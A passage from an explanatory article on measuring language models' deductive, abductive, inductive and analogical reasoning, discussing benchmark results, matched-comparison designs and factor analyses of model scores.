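| MedQDx (diagnosis by questioning) | 40 | 34 | 36 | 32 |
| Med-Inquire (diagnosis) | 22 | 44 | 28 | 20 |
| VivaBench (diagnosis, as in an oral exam) | 52 | 58 | 48 | 40 |
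| DDXPlus (diagnosis, one answer) | 32 | 22 | 26 | 42 |
| Cloud-OpsBench (faults in cloud systems) | 6 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| AthenaBench (identifying hackers, passive) | 30 | 44 | 26 | 20 |

Cloud-OpsBench is the closest of these to the shop's outage. A model has to name both the type of fault and the component that failed, and the four smaller models never managed it. But the researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning or set it to the minimum, and they ran each of the 50 cases once. The eight models also don't include the strongest ones available in late 2026. The scores therefore probably understate how well AI can find faults.

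Salimi and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial system that picks from a list of options without generating text. It got 88.0% on e-CARE, better than most of the language models. On True Detective, a set of long mysteries, it got 36.0%, compared with 73.3% for the best language model. Both tasks count as hypothesis selection, so even a separate score for that stage would combine the quite different demands of judging which of two short explanations is more plausible and weighing many clues against several suspects.

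### Long traces, poor questions and fixed ideas

AbductionBench also examined the reasoning that models wrote before answering. Asking for written reasoning helped most when the model had to link several premises, and on one logic dataset it raised Qwen-3.5-4B's score from 13.3% to 68.0%. It often lowered scores when the model had to come up with a hypothesis freely. For example, GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 76.7% to 64.7% on a task about mechanisms in materials science.

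Longer traces tended to go with wrong answers. On short inputs, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5% of the time when it wrote two steps and 53.1% when it wrote eight. Gemini-3.8-Flash's accuracy fell from 74.2% at six steps to 47.9% at twelve. Very short traces could also go with wrong answers, as Gemma-4-31B was right 18.4% of the time with one step and 78.6% with six. The pattern also held within individual datasets, but cases in the same dataset differ in difficulty, and hard cases probably lead models to write more. These figures therefore don't show that cutting a trace short would help.

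In the interactive tasks, a judge decided whether each question or test moved the investigation towards the right answer. The share that did so fell as the episodes went on, from 52% to 25% for Gemini-3.8-Flash and from 37% to 18% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Some of this decline occurs because a model finishes early when it understands a case, so later turns come more often from cases it doesn't understand. The judge also knew the answer, which may have made some sensible questions look irrelevant. For example, a doctor may sensibly rule out a heart attack before diagnosing indigestion, but a judge who knows it was indigestion may call that question irrelevant.

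The models reached the right answer 39.7% of the time when their first question was relevant and 16.6% of the time when it was not. This could be because a relevant question produced useful evidence or because the model already had the right idea.

The passive task gives the clearest sign of a weakness. In each AthenaBench case, the model reads 15 to 25 pieces of evidence about a cyberattack over four to six turns, and after each turn it names the group it considers responsible. In 78.5% of the 400 episodes, the model named the same group every time. It started with a wrong answer and ended with the right one in only seven episodes, and it started right and ended wrong in two. Six of the eight models were no more accurate at the end than at the beginning.

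Salimi and colleagues conclude that models fix on their first explanation and fail to update it. That would be a serious fault in a system that diagnoses outages, where early evidence is often misleading. But a model that knows little about hacker groups would also gain little from more evidence. Revising an answer also doesn't necessarily improve it. Qwen-3.5-2B changed its answer in 48% of episodes and never named the right group.

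Scores may also depend on whether models can see their previous answers. In AthenaBench they could. Leelawat and Griffin hid previous answers by starting each turn with a fresh prompt, and GPT-5's average mark was 1.79 over the course of a case and 2.41 at the end. The tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison, but running AthenaBench with the earlier answers hidden would be an easy way to test whether seeing them is the problem.

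### Matching relations in an analogy

A good test of analogy has to separate shared relations from surface similarity. Suppose the evaluator describes the shop's outage and two earlier incidents. In one, someone unplugged the same database before dawn. In the other, resent messages overloaded the mail server. The unplugged database looks more like tonight's failure, but the mail server incident has the matching structure. A model that picks the mail server and recommends pausing the checkout servers has carried over the relevant relation. If both earlier incidents had involved resending, a model could have chosen correctly from surface similarity alone.

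Researchers often use strings of letters instead, because these require almost no outside knowledge. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give this example: if *abcd* becomes *abce*, what does *ijkl* become? Most people answer *ijkm*, because they apply the relation "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". The answer *ijke* copies the letter and ignores that relation. It still follows a rule, "replace the last letter with *e*", so calling it wrong relies on a convention about which rule is the natural one.

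A model might also answer *ijkm* because it has seen the alphabet so many times. To test for this, the evaluator can change the alphabet, for example by swapping *m* and *t* so that the order runs *…j k l t n o…*. Now *abcd* still becomes *abce*, but *ijkl* should become *ijkt*. A solver who falls back on the ordinary alphabet will answer *ijkm*, and one who copies the *e* will answer *ijke*, so the answer shows which method the solver used.

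### The dispute over altered alphabets

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy, including most types of letter-string problem. They concluded that the model had developed an ability to reason by analogy without specific training. *Response* (2023) questioned whether GPT-3 was reasoning or reciting its training data, and tested it on non-standard versions of the letter-string problems.

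Lewis and Mitchell then ran a larger test with GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and more than 250 people. They reordered 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On simple problems, people still did well and the models did much worse. On complicated problems, both did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell found similar weaknesses in other tasks. In puzzles with a grid of numbers, moving the blank square from its usual corner lowered the models' scores but not people's. Replacing the numbers with symbols made little difference to either. In analogies between stories, the models' choices depended on the order of the options. They concluded that the models' ability was much less robust than people's.

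Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that language models can solve the altered versions too. In the version of the paper published in 2025, the models did better when they could run code to help with steps such as counting.

A model can fail a problem on an altered alphabet because it didn't identify the relation or because it lost track of positions in the unfamiliar sequence. If using code to count removes most of the errors, the model had probably identified the relation but lost track of positions. Lewis and Mitchell have a partial answer, since they had asked the models for the letter before or after a given one in each altered alphabet, and the models were usually right. But finding one neighbour is easier than keeping track of a whole string, so that check doesn't rule out trouble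 with counting.

### Newer results on analogy

Altered alphabets no longer defeat the better models. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 1,200 problems each in an alphabet with all 26 letters scrambled. In half of the problems the relevant letters were next to each other in the new alphabet, and in the other half they were two places apart. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

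| Model | Adjacent letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

People in an earlier study solved 51.5% of the harder kind of problem, and four of the five models scored higher, though the researchers did not test people and models side by side. The results show that Lewis and Mitchell's finding doesn't hold for language models in general, but not who was right about GPT-3 and GPT-4, which were much weaker. The problems follow a published design and use a single scrambled alphabet, so it would be useful to repeat the test with a new alphabet for every problem.

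*The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) examined how models internally represent pairs of stories that share a structure but few words. When a model solved the analogy, its representations of the two stories tended to line up more closely than when it failed. One would expect this if the model were matching relations, but the correlation doesn't show that the alignment produced the answer.

Accuracy on letter-string problems doesn't show how a model went wrong. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) describes a way to separate errors that follow a plausible but unintended rule, such as always ending in the same letter, from errors that follow no identifiable rule. Following an unintended rule is a milder fault than answering at random, because the model has found a pattern, even if most people would choose a different one.

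A single analogy score can also hide large differences between tasks. Long and colleagues tested six kinds of change, including sorting a string and repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. With letters two places apart, Qwen3.8-27B repaired only 3% of the sequences, so it must have averaged about 75% on the other five to reach its overall score of 62.7%.

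## Experiments that vary the kind of inference and hold the rest fixed

Suppose a model scores 90% on a benchmark of logic puzzles and 60% on a benchmark of medical cases. The model may be better at deduction than at abduction, or the gap may come from other differences between the benchmarks. The medical cases are probably longer and require knowledge of diseases, and the model may have to write a diagnosis, whereas it answers the puzzles with only "true" or "false". With simpler cases and harder puzzles, the same model could score higher on abduction.

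A matched comparison changes the inference type while keeping the content, format and difficulty of the questions as constant as possible. Peirce's argument about the urn suggests how to do this. It has a rule (all the balls in this urn are red), a case (these balls come from this urn) and a result (these balls are red), and each type of inference uses two of these to reach the third. So an experimenter can write one rule, one case and one result, and hide a different one for each type of inference.

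### One rule, one case and one result

With the online shop's servers, the rule might be that every server that gets the update goes silent. The case is that server 7 got the update, and the result is that it went silent.

| Inference | What the solver is given | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule and case | What happened to server 7? | It went silent. |
| Abduction | Rule and result | Why did server 7 go silent? | It got the update. |
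| Induction | Case and result | What does the update do to servers? | It makes them go silent. |

The three questions are about the same servers and use nearly the same words. If each has three options, a difference in scores can't be due to the subject or the number of options.

The questions still differ in other ways. The rule and the case guarantee the result, but the rule and the result don't guarantee the case, because something else, such as a power cut, could have caused the result. One silent server is poor evidence for a rule, so the inductive question would need perhaps a dozen servers and would be longer. Analogy doesn't fit the scheme, because the solver needs a source case instead of a rule.

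Because the questions come in sets, the experimenter can compare a model's answers within each set. Suppose a model answers the deductive and abductive questions from 200 sets. It gets only the deductive question right in 50 sets, only the abductive one right in 20, and both right or both wrong in the other 130. Its accuracy is higher on the deductive questions by (50 − 20) / 200, or 15 percentage points. If an obscure subject makes the model miss both questions in a set, the gap isn't affected.

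McNemar's test, a standard test for paired answers, checks whether chance could easily produce such a gap. The test statistic is (50 − 20)² / (50 + 20), or about 12.9. If the model were equally good at both, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty.

### Turning syllogisms round

In *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ando and colleagues (2025) came close to this design for deduction and abduction. They wrote 27 sets of terms, such as "balls", "are white" and "were in the bag". From each set they made eight deductive and eight abductive questions, for a total of 216 of each. The options were always a statement, its negation and "neither".

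In one set, the rule is that everything sold at a shop is waterproof, and the solver learns that some shoes are waterproof. The deductive question is what follows, and the answer is "neither", since the shoes may have come from another shop. The abductive question is what would explain why the shoes are waterproof, and the answer is that they are sold at this shop.

If the rule is instead that everything waterproof is sold at the shop, it now follows that the shoes are sold there. But being sold there doesn't explain why they are waterproof, so the answer to the abductive question is "neither".

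The researchers tested four models, first with no examples and then with eight worked examples in the prompt. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Deduction, no examples | Abduction, no examples | Deduction, eight examples | Abduction, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33.8 | 31.0 | 46.3 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4 | 72.2 | 41.7 | 95.8 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 | 28.7 |
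| Llama 3 70B | 53.2 | 37.0 | 84.7 | 75.5 |

Every model did worse on abduction, with or without examples. GPT-4 scored 41.7%, above the 33% expected from guessing among three options but below the 50% it would have scored by always choosing "neither", which was correct for half of the questions. It got all 108 of those questions wrong. On the other 108, which had a good explanation among the options, it got 90 right, or 83%.

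Abe and colleagues also compared GPT-4's abductive answers with the answers that would have been correct for deductive questions. Their figures imply that on 103 of the 108 questions it failed completely, GPT-4 chose the statement that followed from the premises. With the second rule about the shop, that means answering that the shoes are sold there, which must be true if the premises are but isn't an explanation. When nothing followed from the premises, GPT-4 usually found the right explanation. So it seems to have been reasonably good at both kinds of inference but bad at telling which one a question required.

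The wrong answers are also more tempting in the abductive questions than in the deductive ones. When "neither" is correct, one of the other options in an abductive question is certainly true, while the tempting option in a deductive question is only plausible. GPT-4 got 66 more questions right on deduction than on abduction, and 48 of those came from questions where "neither" was correct. Without that option and the questions that needed it, the gap might have been about 17 points instead of 31.

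The subject of the question also affected scores. GPT-4 scored 47% on abduction when the rule was believable and 35% when it contradicted common knowledge, as in "All things that are made in the sweet restaurant are spicy". In an unmatched comparison, researchers could easily mistake a difference like this for one between types of inference.

The models could write at most ten tokens, so they had no room to reason before answering. The GPT-4 version tested was from June 2023. A current model that reasons at length might detect that a question calls for an explanation, so these scores are a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026.

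### The same logic in different words

In *Disentangling Logic*, Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave deductive and abductive questions the same format in a benchmark called ContextHub. Its 18,240 questions use propositional logic, which deals with how "and", "or", "not" and "if" connect whole statements. A program generated logical templates, such as "if A or B is true, then C is true", at four levels of difficulty. A deductive question states whether the basic statements are true and asks whether the final one is, while an abductive question asks for an explanation of what has been observed. The correct answers were split equally among "true", "false" and "not determined".

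Most of the models did better on deduction than on abduction, and this held for most subjects. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 1.5, all now superseded. The program derived every answer from logical rules, so some of the abductive questions may be deductions that run backwards. If so, the gap would partly reflect the difficulty of working in an unfamiliar direction.

Hua and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when the logic stays the same and the words change. They wrote each skeleton with abstract letters, then had a language model turn it into short passages about subjects such as health, religion and mathematics. The table shows GPT-4o's deductive scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

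| Difficulty | Abstract letters | Worst subject | Best subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 100.0 | 67.4 | 89.5 |
| Level 2 | 98.5 | 62.7 | 74.5 |
| Level 3 | 91.7 | 45.8 | 62.0 |
| Level 4 | 83.5 | 39.8 | 52.9 |

At the hardest level, replacing letters with ordinary sentences lowered GPT-4o's score by at least 30 points, although the inference was the same. That drop is as large as the gap between deduction and abduction for GPT-4 in the syllogism study. Smaller models could do better with sentences. At level 2, Llama 3.1 8B scored 52 with letters and between 66 and 77 with ordinary sentences. So a researcher who compared deduction in symbols with abduction in stories could find very different gaps, depending on the model.

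### Claims that the evidence only partly supports

Problems drawn from real text are harder to match across types of inference. *Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues, 2024) introduces RECV, a benchmark built from 1,500 claims from Wikipedia, climate debates and social media rumours. The model has to decide whether the evidence given with each claim supports or refutes it. Annotators labelled a problem deductive if the evidence directly determined the answer, and abductive if the solver had to infer the most plausible conclusion.

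The researchers tested Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with several kinds of prompt. These are the average percentages of wrong answers:

| Source of the claims | Deductive questions | Errors (%) | Abductive questions | Errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (Wikipedia) | 471 | 10.3 | 29 | 32.0 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER (climate claims) | 398 | 15.6 | 102 | 48.6 |
| PHEMEPlus (rumours) | 464 | 20.1 | 36 | 44.7 |

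Error rates on abductive questions are two to three times as high as on the other type. Both types used the same models, prompts and answer options but different claims, so the comparison is only partly matched.

Many of the abductive errors may reflect caution. Annotators judged that the evidence supported 88 of the 102 abductive climate claims, so a program that always answered "supported" would have made 14 errors. GPT-4 made 21, the fewest of any model. The models made about 50 errors on average, and at least 36 of those must have come from rejecting claims that the annotators accepted.

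One example shows why a careful reader might agree with the models. The claim is that climate change on Pluto is probably seasonal, but the evidence is entirely about Neptune. The expected answer is "supported", because Pluto is near Neptune and probably resembles it. A model that did not draw this conclusion would be applying a stricter standard of evidence. The inference also looks more like an analogy than an abduction, since it applies a feature of Neptune to Pluto.

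Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues suggest that models tend not to commit to an answer when evidence is incomplete. This might explain why models often made more errors when they had to write an explanation before answering. GPT-4's errors on the abductive climate claims, for example, rose from 21 to 48.

The deductive labels have problems too. In one question, the claim is that Peking University is in a unitary sovereign state in East Asia, and the evidence is that it is a Chinese university in Beijing. All the models answered "supported", which the researchers counted as an error. But China is a unitary state in East Asia, so the models seem to have been right.

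The annotators also agreed less than the published figures suggest. For the Wikipedia claims, the researchers report a score of 0.75 on Bennett's S, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa that assumes every label is equally likely by chance. If the annotators had two labels to choose from, they agreed on 87.5% of questions. But about 94% of these questions were labeled deductive, and two people who each applied that label to a random 94% would agree about 89% of the time. The labels can't be arbitrary, because the models' error rates differ so much between them, but they may separate strong evidence from weak evidence rather than deduction from abduction.

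### Opposite results in 2024

Two older studies compared ways of learning a task and reached nearly opposite conclusions. The first, *An Incomplete Loop* (Liu, Neubig and Andreas, 2024), tested models on several tasks, including working out simple functions. For example, a model might see that 4 becomes 67 and 9 becomes 167, along with three more pairs, and have to say what 15 becomes. The hidden function multiplies a number by 20 and subtracts 13, so the answer is 287.

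The researchers posed each problem in three ways. The version they called deductive gave the model the rule. The inductive version gave it only the examples, and the abductive version had it propose rules from the examples, pick one and apply it. GPT-4-turbo was right 30% of the time with examples alone and 96% with the rule. Proposing its own rule also helped, though a model's skill at proposing rules generally did not predict how well it learned from examples.

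This comparison holds the task constant but not the information, so a solver given the rule has less to do. Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in number-list puzzles, where models were much better at applying a correct rule than at finding one. When Liu and colleagues moved from functions to translating Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, most models struggled even when given a word list and grammar notes. So the advantage of deduction depended on having a rule that was easy to apply.

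The other study, by Cheng and colleagues (2024), found that induction was the stronger ability. In their method, SolverLearner, a model infers a function from examples and writes it as code, which a computer then runs. The model's score therefore doesn't suffer from mistakes in applying a correct rule. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at finding the functions in most of the tasks, but it was weaker at applying rules itself, especially unfamiliar ones such as arithmetic in a different number base. In base 9, for example, 7 + 5 is written 13, but a model may give the base-10 answer, 12.

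The two results are compatible. Multiplying by 20 and subtracting 13 is easy once the rule is known, whereas base-9 arithmetic is harder for a model because its training data contain far more arithmetic in base 10. Whether models did better at deduction or induction depended on which rules the researchers chose and what had to apply them. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo, but current benchmarks can produce the same conflict.

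### A pooled comparison

Salimi and colleagues' survey pooled published results from three papers that tested more than one type of inference: the RECV study, the paper that introduced the UniADILR dataset (Sheng and colleagues, 2025), and *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?* UniADILR covers deduction, induction and abduction, and was designed to test whether models can handle logical rules they haven't seen before. Sheng and colleagues found that models were weak at this when they tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and two of T5, an older Google model.

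Each result in the pool is the accuracy of one model on one dataset with one method. The median was 79.96% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. Models with high deductive scores often had low abductive ones. Salimi and colleagues advise caution and call for more controlled studies, because few experiments tested the same model in the same way on several types of inference, and most benchmarks cover only one type.

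The inductive results also call for caution because, apart from UniADILR, they come from only two datasets, bAbI's task 16 (the question about Greg the swan) and CLUTRR (the question about Jim's grandfather). A current language model probably doesn't need induction to answer either kind of question. The inductive median, the lowest in the comparison, is therefore based partly on questions that may belong to another type.

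The abductive median also depends heavily on which papers contributed the most results, and it would have been higher with more results from RECV. RECV reports 45 abductive error rates, one for each combination of model, prompt and source, and only two correspond to an accuracy below 42.5%. The low median must therefore come mostly from the other two papers, which include results from some much weaker models.

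### How the order can reverse

The order was almost the reverse on LogiEval, the benchmark of exam questions discussed earlier. The seven models tested averaged 76% on deduction, 82% on induction and 84% on abduction, so deduction ranked last instead of first.

The number of options could explain part of the conflict. Suppose a solver knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest from n options. Its expected accuracy is

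accuracy = k + (1 − k) / n

A solver that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will average 75% with two options and 62.5% with four, but only about 50% if it has to write the answer. In *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?*, three of the five deductive datasets ask whether a statement is true, and one of those three also allows "uncertain". Both inductive datasets ask for a written answer, and one of the abductive datasets asks the model to write a hypothesis. Exam questions about explanations usually list the candidates, which removes much of the disadvantage of having to write an answer.

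Answer format can also change which approach works best, not only the odds of a lucky guess. In Zheng and colleagues' analogy experiment, the approach that did best on multiple-choice puzzles did worse than answering directly when models had to write out the symbols.

Difficulty probably matters just as much. An author can make a deductive question as hard as they like by adding premises. GPT-4o's score on ContextHub's abstract questions fell from 100 to 83.5 between the easiest and hardest levels, and putting the questions in ordinary sentences lowered it much further. Deduction would rank above most other types of inference on a benchmark of short deductions, but might rank last on one full of intricate exam puzzles. Neither ranking would be good evidence about deduction in general, because there is no obvious way to match deductive and abductive questions for difficulty.

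The scoring rule can also change the order, because marking against a single reference explanation lowers abductive scores but rarely affects deductive ones.

The models also differed, because LogiEval tested reasoning models and the matched studies and the pool did not. Long reasoning may help more with some types of inference than others, so part of the reversal could be a real change in what models are good at. Testing reasoning models on the matched syllogisms would be an easy way to check.

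### Comparing models instead of types

It is easier to show that two models have different strengths across types of inference than to show that one type is harder than another, because both models can answer the same questions, with the same options, wording and scoring rule. Harder abductive questions would probably lower both models' scores, but that alone would not explain why one model is ahead on deduction and the other on abduction.

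In the syllogism study, with eight examples, GPT-4 beat Llama 3 70B by 11 points on deduction but lost to it by 47 on abduction. Much of the gap on abduction came from questions where "neither" was the right explanation, of which GPT-4 got 3% right and Llama 63%. That may reflect how well each model learned from the examples what counts as an explanation, rather than how well it explains things. Even so, GPT-4's deductive score alone would have been a poor predictor of its abductive score.

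Models' profiles can therefore differ even when the questions are closely matched, but these studies do not establish a fixed order of difficulty for the types of inference. Deduction came first in the pooled comparison but last on LogiEval, and induction was the weaker ability in one 2024 study but the stronger in the other. A developer who reads that language models are "bad at abduction" needs to know which models were tested, what the comparison was, and how many answer options the models had.

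## Whether the kinds of inference are separate abilities

Matched comparisons show how much harder one kind of inference is than another for a given model. Psychologists who study human intelligence usually start instead by checking whether people who do well on one test also do well on another. If the models that are best at deduction were always the best at induction, abduction and analogy too, one ability might explain all four scores, and a profile of them would add little to a single score.

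### Finding a factor in a table of correlations

The standard tool for this is factor analysis, a statistical method that psychologists have used since the early twentieth century. It starts from correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose an evaluator gives 100 models two deductive tests (syllogisms and proofs) and two abductive ones (medical diagnoses and server outages), and finds these correlations:

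| | Syllogisms | Proofs | Diagnoses | Outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 1 | | | |
| Proofs | 0.72 | 1 | | |
| Diagnoses | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1 | |
| Outages | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1 |

Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would produce such a table. With one factor, each model's score on each test is

score = loading × factor + error

where the scores and the factor are on a standard scale with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The loading is how strongly the test depends on the factor, and the error covers whatever is peculiar to that test. If a single factor lies behind all the tests, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Here, loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 reproduce the whole table. For syllogisms and proofs, for example, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

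Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variance (the spread of scores between models) that the factor accounts for. The four squares average 0.69, so the factor accounts for 69% of the variance overall.

If deduction and abduction were separate abilities, the two deductive tests should correlate more with each other than with the abductive ones. But in this table, syllogisms correlate more with diagnoses than with proofs. If the correlations between deductive and abductive tests had been only 0.2, with the other two unchanged, a single factor could not have reproduced them all, and the evaluator would have needed a second.

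In factor analysis, researchers name each factor by looking at which tests load on it and guessing what those tests have in common. The number of factors depends on the stopping rule. A common one, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding factor would in a table of random numbers.

### One factor behind ten benchmarks

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis left them with one factor. These are the loadings:

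| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 0.943 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solve programming problems | 0.926 |
| SciCode | Write code for scientific research | 0.922 |
| AA-LCR | Reason over long documents | 0.875 |
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 0.870 |
| IFBench | Follow precise instructions | 0.861 |
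| Terminal-Bench | Complete tasks on a computer's command line | 0.834 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer exam questions in many subjects | 0.825 |
| τ-Bench | Help simulated customers by using software tools | 0.818 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard expert questions | 0.768 |

The squares of these loadings average 0.75, so one factor accounts for 75% of the variance. A model's performance on science questions predicts fairly well how it will do at programming or customer service.

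But none of the ten benchmarks isolates induction, abduction or analogy. The mathematics problems are deductive, and only some of the command-line tasks require finding the cause of a fault. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a good test of abduction would load on the same factor.

Haznitrama and colleagues have one result on a type that is missing, from testing ten models from 2025 on Raven's matrices, grid puzzles that require finding a rule and applying it. Scores on the picture version had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on the general benchmarks. This is probably because the models had trouble seeing the pictures, rather than because finding rules is a separate ability. GPT-5 solved 28% of the picture puzzles and 54% of a multiple-choice version written in symbols, and two of the ten models scored below chance on the pictures. People found the pictures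 much easier than the symbols, averaging 81% on the pictures in an earlier study and 43% on the symbols in a small pilot.

The correlations also depend on the range of models sampled. A sample that runs from tiny models to the best available will produce high correlations on almost any pair of tests, because the strong models beat the weak ones at nearly everything. Among models of similar strength, the correlations can disappear. On LogiEval, the benchmark of exam questions discussed earlier, the published totals of the seven models were within three points of each other, and the correlation between their deductive and abductive scores works out at about −0.6. Seven models are far too few to establish a negative relation, and LogiEval's tables have errors, but someone choosing between the leading models is comparing a group like this one, not 156 models of every strength.

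### Is the general factor only size?

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two earlier studies. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and three other researchers analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They had tried to group the tests by the abilities in a leading theory of human intelligence, but that grouping did not fit the data.

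The three factors from 2023 are hard to interpret as a split between inductive and deductive inference because some of the test labels are questionable. Tests labelled inductive loaded on the reasoning factor, and tests labelled deductive loaded on comprehension. But one of the "inductive" tests was BBQ, which measures social bias, and one of the "deductive" tests was bAbI, which includes the inductive question about Greg the swan as well as the deductive one about Gertrude the sheep.

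Kearns suspects that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size, measured by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Suppose a school tests arithmetic, vocabulary and drawing in children aged five to fifteen. The scores will correlate strongly because older children do better at everything. To find out whether drawing is a separate talent, the school has to compare children of the same age. In the 2023 study, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

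To test this, Kearns used 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted. So size explains only some of the agreement between tasks. Scale could still account for part of the rest, because two models with the same parameter count may have trained on very different amounts of text.

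Kearns then compared ordinary factor analysis with a "structured capabilities model", which lets model size influence each factor and replaces the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped one, since scores level off near the guessing rate and near 100%. In the ordinary analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

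Kearns concludes that the dominant factor proves to be an illusion once size is taken into account. But an analysis that used the S-shaped relation without size split the variance almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve, much more than size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Adding size did improve two standard measures that reward a good fit and penalise complexity. The structured model also predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than a rival method, though chance could easily explain the difference.

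Whichever account of the dominant factor is right, the smaller factors don't correspond to types of inference. The first covers counting objects, working out dates and evaluating logical expressions. The second covers sarcasm, jokes and judgements about causes and, more weakly, spotting fallacies and solving logic puzzles. The third covers keeping track of a changing situation over many steps. Deductive tasks appear under more than one factor, and one of those factors also includes causal judgement, which is closer to abduction. Kearns's data come from a leaderboard that recorded only which option each model rated most probable, so the models did no written reasoning. A similar analysis of current reasoning models might give different factors.

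### Eight factors, none of them an inference type

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found more structure with a wider range of tests. They gave 60 models 44 tasks, including summarising documents, answering medical questions and detecting toxic comments, and kept eight factors. These include general language understanding, reading long documents, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning.

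The eight factors were fairly stable. All of them reappeared with little change when the researchers removed a random 30% of the models, and leaving out any single task made almost no difference. When the analysis allowed only six or seven factors, some of the eight merged or disappeared.

This is compatible with the finding of one general factor. Maimon and colleagues used a method that keeps the factors uncorrelated, which spreads anything all the tasks share over the eight factors. They also used a different stopping rule. Some of the factors are also weak. The strongest positive loading on "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, so the factor explains only about 14% of the variance in even its most typical task.

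The study's most useful tasks for comparing inference types test entailment, meaning whether one statement follows from another. If deduction were a distinct ability, these tasks should load on the same factor. Instead, two of them (MNLI and Contract-NLI) load on general language understanding, and two others (QNLI and RTE) load on a separate factor along with a test of social bias. These tasks test deduction only imperfectly, because everyday entailment is looser than logical validity. Still, the factors found across the 44 tasks don't correspond to deduction, induction, abduction and analogy.

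That may be due more to the tasks than to the models. A factor for abduction can only appear if several tasks require abduction and differ in other respects. Few of these 44 tasks seem designed for that.

### Checks on a proposed ability

An evaluator who suspects that abduction is a separate ability can design tests to find out, instead of analysing existing benchmarks. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) recommends that researchers draw up a nomological network before they write the tests. A nomological network is a map of how an ability should relate to particular tasks and to other abilities, an idea that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955. Freiesleben considers it necessary for establishing construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said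 to measure.

Researchers can then test the map of expected relations between abilities in two ways. Convergent analysis checks whether scores correlate where the map predicts a relation, as between reasoning and working memory. Discriminant analysis checks whether scores are uncorrelated where the map predicts no relation, as between reasoning and emotional intelligence in Freiesleben's example.

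For inference types, the evaluator could write four tests, with a multiple-choice and a written version for both deduction and abduction. If the types are separate abilities, the two deductive tests should correlate more with each other than either does with the abductive test in the same format. If instead the two deductive tests correlated at 0.60 and the two multiple-choice tests at 0.85, the scores would reflect skill at multiple choice more than deduction, and it would be misleading to call the result of either deductive test a "deduction score". Repeating this with different subject matter would show whether knowledge explains the correlations. Such checks are hard to run with people, who get tired, but one model can take any number of tests.

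A failed check could mean that the deductive test is bad or that deduction isn't a distinct ability. Freiesleben thinks researchers should usually suspect the test first, because the people who build AI benchmarks have only recently begun to adopt psychologists' standards. That is sensible advice, but it has a limit. If results from several careful tests of abduction still couldn't be distinguished from results on tests of deduction, blaming the tests would become an excuse for keeping a theory that doesn't fit the evidence.

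Freiesleben's own map of abilities, borrowed from research on people, puts deductive and inductive tasks under a single ability called reasoning. If this map is right, we should expect high correlations between the two.

### A correlation of 0.95 and a gap of 30 points

Suppose future studies find that deductive and abductive scores correlate almost perfectly. It would be tempting to conclude that one score is enough. Here are five imaginary models:

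| Model | Deduction (%) | Abduction (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 72 | 42 | 57 |
| Beech | 80 | 47 | 63.5 |
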